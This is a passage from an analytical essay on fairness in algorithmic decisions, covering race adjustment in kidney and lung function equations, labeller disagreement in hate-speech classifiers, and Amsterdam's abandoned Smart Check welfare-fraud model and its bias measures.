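*Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (Williams, 2023) makes the best argument for keeping the adjustment. Williams points out that the original equations led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured filtration. Suppose guidelines rule out a drug for patients with a filtration rate below 30, and a Black patient and a white patient both have a measured rate of 31. If the median errors in the table applied to them, the 2009 equation would put both above 30, so both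 would get the drug. The 2021 equation would estimate 27.4 for the Black patient and 34.9 for the white patient, so only the white patient would get it. The race-free equation treats people with the same blood test alike, but these two patients need to be treated according to how well their kidneys work.

The main reason for removing race, given by Inker and colleagues, is that it is a social category and not a biological one. That reason isn't enough by itself, because a social category can still carry statistical information, and the multiplier did make estimates more accurate on average.

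The objection is stronger when it concerns individuals. The 2009 equation gives a man with one Black and one white parent an estimate of 18.0 or 20.9, depending on whether someone records him as Black. The right multiplier also seems to vary between Black populations. Inker and colleagues cite research on African Europeans that supports a smaller adjustment than the American one. European laboratories have largely avoided the question. According to *CYSTATIN C*, their federation still supports the 2009 equation but without the Black multiplier, so the man with an estimate of 19.1 in Boston would get 18.0 in Paris.

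Whether the equation adjusts for race affects how healthy communities appear. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* compared the equations in a multiethnic European population. With the race multiplier, people of Ghanaian and African Surinamese origin had slightly better estimated kidney filtration than people of non-African descent. Without it, or with the 2021 equation, their estimates were about 9 to 10 points worse. We can't tell from the estimates alone which result is right.

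Race was standing in for something that raises creatinine without harming the kidneys. A programmer can correct for it without knowing what it is, by adding the result of a second blood test to the equation. That test measures cystatin C, another substance that the kidneys clear from the blood, whose level at a given filtration rate doesn't vary by race. When Inker and colleagues tested the equations, the one that combined cystatin C with creatinine and left out race had a gap of 3.0, about the same as the 2009 equation, which used race.

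The obstacle is mostly practical. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* notes that the cystatin C test is relatively expensive and not widely available. NIDDK, the American government's kidney research institute, considers the combined equation particularly important when an estimate is close to a limit for drug dosing or transplant eligibility. A hospital could follow that advice without testing everybody. But where only creatinine is available, it has to choose between treating patients differently by race and accepting a larger racial gap in accuracy. Many American hospitals have accepted the gap by adopting the 2021 equation, though McGovern (2026), in *From Equation to Equity*, reports that health systems have adopted it unevenly.

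### Lung tests and the definition of normal

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties have moved away from race-based tools. Lung medicine is the closest comparison, but a second test can't solve the problem as it can in kidney medicine, because the machine a patient blows into already measures the air directly. The lung equation supplies the normal value for someone of the patient's age, sex and height, and older versions also used race.

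Suppose a Black woman breathes out 2.4 litres, and the normal value is 2.7 litres for Black women like her and 3.0 litres for all women like her. She is at 89% of normal by the first standard and 80% by the second. Measuring her lungs cannot show which comparison is correct. If polluted air or poverty has lowered the average among Black women, using a separate norm for them means counting that damage as healthy.

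Diao and colleagues returned to race adjustment in *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (2024), which compared race-based equations from 2012 with race-neutral ones from 2022. They projected that switching to the race-neutral equations could raise annual disability payments to Black veterans by more than $1 billion and cut those to white veterans by $0.5 billion. It could also change whether 2.28 million people qualify for jobs that require a minimum lung function. A lower score can qualify a Black veteran for more compensation but disqualify a Black applicant from a job. The two sets of equations predicted symptoms, new disease and death about equally well, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer either.

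## Hate-speech labels and the people who disagree about them

A company that wants software to find abusive comments, usually called a toxicity classifier, has to start from people's opinions, because no instrument can measure how offensive a comment is. The classifier's builders write guidelines on what counts as toxic, pay several people to label each comment, and treat the majority's answer as the ground truth. One popular dataset, from Google's Jigsaw unit, has 1.8 million comments, each labeled by four to ten people (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021, *The Disagreement Deconvolution*).

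Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which giving labellers a definition of hate speech did little to make them agree. In another study, of 24,000 tweets, a majority of labellers called 5% of the tweets hate speech, but they unanimously applied that label to only 1.3%.

If three of five labellers call a comment toxic, a majority vote gives it the same label as a comment that all five called toxic. A classifier that labels 100 comments with this three-to-two split as toxic is 100% accurate by the majority label, though it contradicts 200 of the 500 individual answers. The majority label also doesn't show who the two dissenters were, or whether they clicked the wrong button or understood a joke that the others missed.

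The result also depends on who happens to be on the panel. If 60% of all potential labellers would call a comment toxic, a random panel of five will reach the opposite verdict about 32% of the time. A larger panel would make the verdict more stable, but 40% of potential labellers would still disagree with it.

### Tweets in African American English

Sometimes the majority misunderstands what it is reading. In African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not limited to them, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". Jigsaw's Perspective tool gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

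Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained one classifier on each of two widely used sets of labelled tweets. They used another program to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words. Among tweets that the labellers had not called offensive, the first classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in the English more typical of white users. The second classifier wrongly flagged 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive.

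The first classifier was nonetheless more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). Given its false positive rate on the dialect tweets, it could be that accurate only if the labellers had called at least 87% of those tweets in the test offensive. A classifier that labelled nearly every such tweet offensive would therefore usually match them. The researchers who built this dataset had searched for tweets containing terms from a hate-speech database, which helps explain why so many had that label. As with rearrest, flaws in the labels also affect the false positive rate. If labellers misread a harmless tweet as offensive, a classifier that labels it the same way is scored as correct.

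Sap and colleagues then tested whether labellers would answer differently if they knew more. Separate groups of workers labelled the same 1,351 tweets, and each group gave five answers per tweet. The table shows how often they answered "yes" about the tweets in African American English.

| What the labellers were told | Offensive to you | Could be offensive to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about dialect or race | 26.9% | 42.5% |
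| The tweet's likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| The author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

All the differences from the first row are statistically significant except the fall from 26.9% to 23.2%. Since the tweets were the same, the extra information probably changed the answers. That doesn't prove the new answers were better. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. But a phrase's meaning in a dialect is a fact that labellers may not know, and a company can include it in the guidelines.

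### What labellers believe

Explaining African American English to annotators may help more than hiring a racially mixed panel. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect posts, which surprised the researchers.

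Ratings of the anti-Black posts were strongly related to people's beliefs. People who scored higher on a questionnaire measuring racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists, rated these posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57 (where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). People who thought hate speech did more harm rated them as more racist, with a correlation of 0.53. For the dialect posts, the correlation between racist beliefs and ratings of racism was only 0.09, so these beliefs explain less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

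In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservatives rated dialect posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberals did. Sap and colleagues also found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and 0.17 with those of people who scored low.

This is weak evidence that Perspective's scores reflect the first group's outlook. The gap narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and it could also have arisen because people in the second group thought nearly all the posts were very racist. Their ratings would then vary little, and any tool's scores would correlate weakly with them.

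### Accuracy when disagreement counts

Classifiers trained on Jigsaw's data look almost perfect when measured by how often their scores rank a pair correctly, the test that ProPublica used for COMPAS. The best published result was 0.95 out of 1. Gordon and colleagues recalculated such results by comparing the classifier's decisions with individual labellers' opinions instead of the majority's.

First they had to separate opinions from slips. Some labellers had seen the same comment twice and changed their answer. If *p* is the chance that an answer differs from the one a person would usually give, two answers will conflict when exactly one of them is a slip. The share of conflicting pairs, *r*, is therefore:

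*r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

For comments that between 55% and 60% of labellers called toxic, 29.1% of repeated answers conflicted, which makes *p*, the chance of a slip, about 17.6%. Suppose six of ten people call such a comment toxic. Slips move a vote closer to an even split, so the settled opinions are probably further apart than 60 to 40. Correcting for slips gives about 65% who think the comment is toxic and 35% who don't.

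A classifier that matched every majority vote would score only 0.73 against these settled opinions. It would catch 49% of the "toxic" answers, because many came from people who were outvoted. A real classifier's score fell from 0.973 to 0.726 on the same test, almost the same result, so matching the majority more closely would hardly have helped. Flagging any comment that a third of people find toxic would catch more of the missed answers, but it would also overrule more people who saw nothing wrong.

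The size of the drop is uncertain. When Gordon and colleagues estimated slips with a second method that doesn't need repeated answers, the perfect imitator scored 0.81.

### Choosing a jury

If labellers disagree and a platform still has to keep or remove the comment, it could at least choose openly whose opinions to follow. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system for doing this. They used 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 labellers had also reported their race, gender, politics and other traits. The system works as follows:

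1. A program learns to predict how each labeller would rate a new comment, using the comment's text, that person's other ratings and the groups they belong to. Film-recommendation services work in a similar way.
2. A moderator describes who should fill each of twelve seats. Four might go to Black women, for example.
3. The program picks labellers at random who fit the descriptions, predicts their ratings and takes the average. The jurors never see the comment.
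4. It repeats this with 100 juries and takes the median result. A result of 1 or more means "toxic".

The moderator can also see how many juries would have decided differently, and the smallest change in the seats that would reverse the verdict. Suppose six jurors have predicted ratings of 0.4 and six have 1.7. The average is 1.05, so the comment is toxic. If one seat moves from the second group to the first, the average falls to 0.94 and the comment is acceptable.

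The predictions were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives one answer for everybody. For Black labellers, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version that used people's groups but not their individual ratings had an average error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from the individual ratings.

Gordon and colleagues asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries, and analysed 16 of these juries. The moderators gave non-white people 2.9 times the representation they had in the original data. On average, their juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that labellers disagreed about more than usual.

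It isn't clear how many of those reversals happened because the jurors were different. The jury system's model also predicted average ratings more accurately than the standard classifier, even when the labellers were the same. A fairer test would have used the same model for the moderators' juries and for a jury that mirrored the original labellers.

The system can't determine which jury is right. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a moderator who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier. A company could also blame an unpopular decision on the jury. The researchers want companies to publish the make-up of their juries and let the public try out alternatives. Users could then see whose opinions counted and argue for a different jury, which they can't do when a majority vote hides the choice.

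### Pictures and missing context

A jury is little use if all its members would misunderstand the post. The caption "a home is not a home without a pet" is sentimental under a photograph of a dog, but under a photograph of a person from an ethnic minority it calls that person an animal. Five labellers who saw only the caption would probably all label it harmless, and they would be wrong about the second post.

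Showing them the picture would solve the problem, and a classifier can also take the picture as input. But the classifier has to consider the words and the picture together. A program that scored them separately and added the scores would miss the insult, because neither is offensive alone.

Human moderators make similar mistakes when they see only part of a post. In January 2025, an Instagram user posted a political poem as a series of images, days before protests against Argentina's president, Javier Milei. Instagram's owner, Meta, removed part of it after moderators assessed only one image, which contained slurs. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned the removal in *Reclaimed Slurs Removal Shows Errors in Instagram Carousel Moderation* and recommended that moderators see every image before they decide.

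Meta has also left up posts that it should have removed. In February 2026, the Oversight Board (2026) overturned Meta's decisions to keep two posts that used emojis to compare Black people to monkeys. A list of banned words would not catch such posts, and banning the monkey emoji would remove many harmless ones.

### Is every ground truth constructed?

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that people construct every ground truth, not just those for contested subjects such as hate speech. Even for a dataset of measurements, someone has chosen the instrument, what to observe and which categories to use. Other choices would have produced other labels. Högberg and colleagues therefore want researchers to treat a model's accuracy as reliable only in a particular context. They call this "situated reliability".

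One of their examples is a dataset that researchers use to test whether programs can recognise poisonous mushrooms. Its labels class mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous, and nobody recorded which ones they were. In another example, a program sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. When its builders merged the types into five, a new program reached 92%. Whether the second program is more useful depends on which differences in terrain matter for landing a rover.

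Högberg and colleagues consider the objection that datasets simply represent natural facts as well as possible. They reply that different choices would have led to a different ground truth. That is true, but the different ground truth might be a less accurate record of the same facts. For example, a mushroom's label doesn't affect whether it is poisonous, and a chemist can test it for toxins.

In another of their examples, researchers cataloguing new craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if they had an earlier image without it. Högberg and colleagues say that some "genuinely fresh" craters were therefore probably labelled as not fresh. But a label can be wrong in this way only if the crater's age doesn't depend on the label.

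They also reject the view that experts are neutral instruments, since doctors disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier assessments. A doctor's label can therefore be wrong, but a biopsy may still reveal whether a patient has a tumour. They argue that more data would not solve the problem, because no amount of data removes the need for choices. They are right about choices of category, though more old images of Mars would correct some of the crater labels.

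In *Discrepancy Ratio*, Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues say that unambiguous labels are easy to get for most machine-learning tasks, with medical images among the exceptions. Gordon and colleagues' figures suggest that how easy it is depends heavily on the task. The table shows how often a program that matched every majority vote would agree with individual labellers, after correction for slips.

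| Task | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Which meaning of a word a sentence uses | 99.7% |
| What object a picture shows | 91.1% |
| How adult a web page's content is | 79.5% |
| Whether an article is credible | 62.6% |

Agreement doesn't prove a label is true, as the pet caption shows, but whoever photographed a cat can usually confirm that it was a cat. Högberg and colleagues are right that people make choices in building any dataset, but those choices matter less when people can use evidence from outside the dataset to find mistakes.

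This kind of check only partly works for hate-speech labels. Speakers of a dialect can say what a phrase means, and a picture can show whom a caption is about. But people who agree on both may still disagree about whether the post is bad enough to remove, and more facts about the post may not settle that disagreement.

### Keeping the disagreement

Dataset builders can avoid some of these problems by publishing every labeller's answer instead of only the majority's. Högberg and colleagues recommend building several ground truths for the same task and testing a model on each. A hate-speech classifier could be tested against one set of labels from people who speak African American English and another from people who don't. A platform could treat a large gap between the results as a warning before using the classifier.

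Some researchers train models to predict how people will split over a comment, such as 60% calling it toxic and 40% not. Gordon and colleagues object that a moderator then learns how many people disagree but not who they are or why. A platform could still use the predicted split to remove comments that nearly everyone finds toxic and send the closely divided ones to a person who can see the whole conversation.

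But human review can be slow. Tech Policy Press' *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* describes how people debated for a year whether a post broke Meta's hate-speech rules. The user who posted it identified as Arab and had not meant to incite hatred against Arabs.

Language models are a tempting alternative because they can label a post in seconds and process long guidelines. In 2024, the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* urged companies that use such tools to monitor whether the tools add to existing imbalances. Language models are also trained on human judgments. Högberg and colleagues note that the developers of one early model relied on 40 contractors to help align it, and warned that these contractors did not represent everyone the model would affect.

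A language model that always gives the same answer to the same post would remove the labeling slips that Gordon and colleagues had to estimate. It would also hide disagreement, because a comment that divides people three to two would get a single label that doesn't show the split. A company could ask the model to predict how different people would answer, but would need those people's real answers to check the predictions.

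## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

A moderator can read a post before judging it, but a welfare official who doubts an application often has to investigate the applicant to find out whether anything is wrong. The investigation can do harm even if the application is in order. In 2019, the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to select welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted no group to face more than its share of unnecessary investigations.

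Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. In 2013, the Dutch tax authorities introduced a risk model to detect childcare benefit fraud. According to Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026), the model treated a non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and drove many families into debt. The scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. While Amsterdam was still working on Smart Check, reporters examined a similar model in Rotterdam. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, that model had ranked welfare recipients partly by their clothing and their fluency in Dutch, and had singled out single mothers from migrant backgrounds.

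### What the city built

The fullest account of Smart Check is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports. When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and refers it to investigators if something looks wrong. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home unannounced. Payments may be late during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

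The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought it could spare up to 125 people from debt collection by catching mistakes before paying out.

The model used 15 facts about each applicant, including their assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age. They also tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes, which can reveal a person's ethnic background. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input and sometimes from pairs of inputs. An official can therefore see how much an applicant's savings, for example, raised or lowered the score.

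The designers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation worthy", using what city staff had concluded at the time as the label. According to Lighthouse Reports, which published a detailed account of its own tests, the city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. The training records also differed from the population the model would score. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The records also contained no evidence of what investigators would have found in applications that caseworkers had let through.

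Sennay Ghebreab, a university researcher whose laboratory the city consulted, saw a further danger. If caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, a model trained on their conclusions could wrongly associate that group with fraud.

### Which kind of equality

The city had to decide what counted as treating groups equally. The table uses figures from Lighthouse Reports to show four ways of comparing how the first version of the model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

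| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who didn't need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of the four measures suggest that the model was harder on non-Dutch applicants. The second suggests the opposite, because a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. As with COMPAS, the measures conflict because the groups have different base rates. The table's figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data and 47% of the Dutch ones were labelled "investigation worthy".

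The city chose the third measure, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. Officials reasoned that needless investigations are a burden that every group should bear equally. They rejected the second measure because they thought it reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable people.

This is a reasonable choice, but it has a drawback. The false positive share is related to the false positive rate as follows:

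false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

Suppose the city had reduced the false positive share to 14% in both groups. With the base rates above, its model would still have flagged 26% of the Dutch applicants who didn't need investigating and 35% of the non-Dutch ones. The groups would carry equal burdens, but an honest non-Dutch applicant would face a greater risk of investigation than an honest Dutch one. Honest applicants would probably care more about that risk than about their group's share of the burden.

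### The first test

In May 2022, the city's analysts tested the model on applications from the previous year. Enforcement staff re-examined the flagged applications to see which flags were right, with no consequences for the applicants. The model's inputs did not include nationality or gender, but it was still 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than people with it. It was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

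The analysts then ran the same test on the caseworkers, which few developers do, and found almost the reverse pattern. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch nationals than other applicants.

The model was trained on the results of caseworkers' referrals, yet it had the opposite bias to theirs. One possible explanation is that caseworkers referred Dutch applicants on weaker evidence. If errors were equally common in both groups, investigators would then find them in a smaller share of the Dutch cases, perhaps 47 in 100 compared with 60 in 100 for non-Dutch applicants. A model trained only on those cases would treat traits common among non-Dutch applicants as signs of risk, although the difference came from the caseworkers' standards. Nobody has shown that this happened in Amsterdam. Errors might have been more common among non-Dutch applicants, or investigators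 might have judged those applicants more harshly.

### How reweighting works

The city tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data, which means making some past cases count more than others. In an invented example, the data contain 100 past cases with Western applicants, 40 of them investigation worthy, and 100 with non-Western applicants, 60 of them investigation worthy.

| | Western | Non-Western |
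|---|---|---|
| Investigation worthy | 40 cases × 1.25 = 50 | 60 cases × 0.83 = 50 |
| Not investigation worthy | 60 cases × 0.83 = 50 | 40 cases × 1.25 = 50 |

After weighting, half of each group counts as investigation worthy. The records themselves are unchanged, but nationality no longer helps to predict the label, so using other facts as a stand-in for nationality doesn't improve the model's predictions. Amsterdam's weights worked in the same direction. The city gave cases with errors less weight if the applicant was non-Western and more if the applicant was Western, and did the reverse for cases without errors.

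Reweighting corrects a mistake in the data if the recorded difference between the groups came from the way caseworkers chose whom to investigate. If errors were really more common in one group, reweighting keeps the model from learning that difference and may make its predictions worse. The records alone can't show which is true, so anyone who reweights the data has to assume an answer.

Reweighting made the false positive share, the city's chosen measure of fairness, almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants. The city also reported that the new model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

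Other measures got worse. The gap between groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, as tends to happen when base rates differ. Full-time parents had been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and this gap widened too. The city hadn't tried to correct the bias against men, which remained.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials about this kind of problem. He wrote that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes, and that the city would struggle to detect it. The city could have tested more combinations of traits, but each group would have been smaller, making its measured error rates less reliable.

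### The pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. It had hoped to investigate fewer people but investigated more, and the share of investigations found to be justified was hardly higher than before. Accounts differ on whether caseworkers also screened the same applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, they did not, so the city couldn't compare the two methods directly.

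The city's threshold explains the extra investigations. The city investigated anyone with a score above 0.56. Suppose that score meant a 56% chance of a problem in the training data, where about half the cases had one. If only 7% of real applicants have a problem but they otherwise resemble those in the training data, the odds at a score of 0.56 become 56 × 7 to 44 × 93, a chance of about 9%. The city would then be investigating people whose applications were very probably fine. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

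The bias is harder to explain because it had changed direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. Lighthouse Reports also found that it wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, a bias the city had not checked for.

The people applying in 2023 may have differed from those in the earlier test, and staff may have judged applications differently once their conclusions had consequences. Chance could also have contributed. Suppose the city scored 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean about 98 were wrongly flagged. Even if the model treated men and women equally in the long run, a gap at least this large would occur about 15% of the time. If the city had wrongly flagged 240 of the men, the same percentage gap would be strong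 evidence of bias.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. He conceded that the city could not definitely say it wasn't discriminating. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had stopped the pilot. He later explained that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

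The city stopped because it couldn't show that Smart Check was fair and because the model brought no gain in accuracy that might have justified the risk. A higher threshold might have reduced the number of investigations, but the city would have had to test it on more applicants and would have investigated some of them for no good reason.

### The Participation Council's objection

Some of the people Smart Check would score had wanted the city to stop much earlier. In autumn 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of welfare recipients and their advocates. Its members persuaded staff to use fewer inputs and leave out age, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that using an algorithm was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications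 were fraudulent.

This objection holds even if the model is unbiased. Suppose 48 of 1,600 applications, or 3%, are fraudulent. If the model catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, the city will investigate 38 fraudulent applications and 155 honest ones. Equal error rates across nationalities would not change those totals. Even if the model wrongly flagged only 5% of honest applications, the city would still investigate about two honest applications for every fraudulent one.

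The project team defended Smart Check by arguing that the city already checked every application and that a better screening method would mean fewer needless investigations. The city makes this case in *Researchworthiness*, its entry for the model in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms. It says the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost every sensitive characteristic, and could help prevent people from receiving money they would later have to repay. The city also promised that one person would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would make the final decision.

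The council counted only fraud, whereas the city's target included any application that needed further investigation, such as one with a serious mistake. The city would therefore count some of the 155 people in the example as successes. If an investigator finds that someone forgot to declare savings, correcting the mistake may save that person from a debt.

The council also asked whether the checks were justified at all, while the city asked whether they would be better than its current ones. Both questions are fair, but the city's defence depended on its prediction that Smart Check would be more proportionate. Investigations went up in the pilot, so the prediction failed by the city's own standard. The city's register entry for the algorithm, last changed in September 2025, lists it as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at choosing whom to investigate.

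Human checks are also a weaker safeguard than they seem. Amnesty International cites a study of VioGén, a Spanish system that scores the risk of repeated domestic violence. Officers could raise a score if they thought the danger was greater, but in 95% of cases they left the score unchanged. Amsterdam planned to train its staff not to trust the model too much, but nobody knows how well that would have worked over several years.

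De Koning thought the Participation Council would never have accepted Smart Check, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, gave more practical reasons for opposing it. She and other advocates thought the real problems were benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, endless paperwork and the city's distrust of recipients. In January 2024, the city council abolished the Participation Council. The city government cited an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

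### A fair model in an unfair system

Narayanan would say that Amsterdam was wrong to look for fairness in the algorithm. He argues that fairness belongs to the whole system that makes a decision, including the officials, the rules they follow and the people they judge. He considers it a category error to call an algorithm fair because of its error rates. He connects this with what Selbst and colleagues in 2019 called the framing trap, in which researchers set aside the organisation around an algorithm to get a neater technical problem.

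The childcare benefits scandal supports his argument. The risk model selected foreign nationals more often, but officials could do so much damage because parents had little chance to contest an accusation. If the tax authorities had equalised the model's error rates and changed nothing else, they might have accused more Dutch parents and fewer migrants, while still leaving all of them without a proper appeal.

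Amsterdam had similar limits on what it could fix in the model. The harm from a wrongful flag depends on what investigators do next. If a flag led only to a phone call about a missing document, the same share of false positives would do far less harm. The city doesn't fully control the consequences, because national law sets many of the penalties. Officials point out in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a draft letter from 2024, that Dutch social security law treats every failure to report required information as fraud. They wanted to distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate abuse and to reduce fines. Either change would help wrongly suspected applicants of every nationality, even if the model stayed the same.

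Narayanan also describes an effect that testing risk scores alone could not have predicted, because it depended on the officials who received them. After Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Within each county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups, but judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did.

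He takes a further argument from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who published *The Science of "Muddling Through"* in 1959. Lindblom thought that for most real decisions, officials can't first decide on their values and then look for the policy that best serves them, as many people imagine they do. Someone may value both liberty and security, but can't say how much of one to give up for the other until they face a choice between particular policies. Officials therefore compare a few concrete options and discover what they value by choosing.

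To program a correct decision, a programmer needs to know the goals in advance. Amsterdam wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of justified ones, no bias against vulnerable groups and better results than its caseworkers, and it chose a precise measure of bias. But these choices didn't settle whether a fairer result for migrants was worth a worse one for parents, or how many extra investigations officials would accept to make the groups more equal. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, thought the project's many protocols had obscured such questions, including what the city meant by bias.

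Narayanan suggests that governments deliberate about values while they build and test a model, so that people can see what each choice would do. Amsterdam's analysts could have shown the city council several versions of Smart Check, along with how many wrongful investigations each version would lead to in each group. Instead, council members learned about the project in the month the city planned to start the pilot, after years of work.

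But the case also shows that "category error" is too strong. The first test found that the model would wrongly flag non-Western applicants nearly twice as often as Western ones. Officials could see that this was a good reason not to use it without having a theory of the whole welfare system. Narayanan accepts that such measures can serve as diagnostics, but objects to treating them as constraints that a system must satisfy. Amsterdam used the false positive share in both ways. It found a problem, then adjusted the data until the figures were nearly equal and took this as permission to continue. Finding the problem was valuable, but the equal figures were a weaker guide than officials thought to how the model would treat the next 1,600 applicants.

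### What caseworkers' discretion had hidden

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein defend algorithms in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). They argue that human discrimination is hard to prove because people can conceal their reasons or fail to understand them. An algorithm's builders have to specify what it should predict and which data it should use. If the law requires them to keep records, an investigator can inspect those choices and rerun the program with different inputs. The builders must also state their goals precisely, which exposes trade-offs that an official exercising discretion might never notice.

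Smart Check, Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, could be tested in ways that a caseworker cannot. Reporters could invent an applicant and see how the model would score them. They could also compare the model before and after reweighting and measure which groups gained or lost. Because European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, Lighthouse Reports sent the city tests to run and received totals for each group. Nobody can rerun a caseworker's decision with only the applicant's nationality changed and be sure that the caseworker is reasoning as before.

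Complaints are a poor substitute for this kind of test. According to the city's draft letter, people made 301 complaints between 2021 and 2023 about how its work and income department treated them. Staff had recorded the word "discrimination" in the subject of only four complaints since 2020. A woman whom a caseworker wrongly refers for investigation cannot know that the same caseworker would have let a similar man through. Someone has to compare many decisions to see the pattern.

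However, the city could have made that comparison at any time without an algorithm, by collecting records of whom caseworkers had referred, what investigators had found and which groups the applicants belonged to. It made the comparison because the analysts wanted a benchmark for their model.

The algorithm didn't expose every trade-off automatically, either. The city missed the bias against parents because it didn't test for it. Reporters found it only because the city agreed to cooperate, though they had spent more than a year fighting for similar material elsewhere. Their reliance on the city's cooperation shows why Kleinberg and his co-authors make their case conditional on rules about keeping and disclosing records.

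When the pilot ended, the city went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Smart Check had wrongly flagged the same groups more often in the pilot, so dropping the model didn't clearly make the process fairer. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, objects that people treat the cancellation as if the city had decided nothing. "It is a decision to go back to the analog process," he told the reporters. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why algorithms should meet a higher standard than people.

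A city that launches a new system arguably takes on a responsibility to show that it works. That may justify stopping Smart Check, but not leaving the caseworkers' bias unaddressed. By March 2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process. The draft letter lists some existing safeguards: a second person checks each decision, staff can take a course on prejudice, and the city doesn't ask for or record applicants' religion or origin. The second check won't remove a bias that both people share. Not recording origin may prevent some discrimination, but it also makes the remaining discrimination harder to measure.

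### Bans, audits and random samples

Amnesty International thinks better measurement can't fix systems like Smart Check. In June 2026, it called on governments to ban risk profiling in welfare, policing and migration, and to stop using it before a ban takes effect (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). Amnesty argues that nobody can observe or reliably measure a person's risk of fraud, and that profiling makes people suspects because they resemble others who broke the rules.

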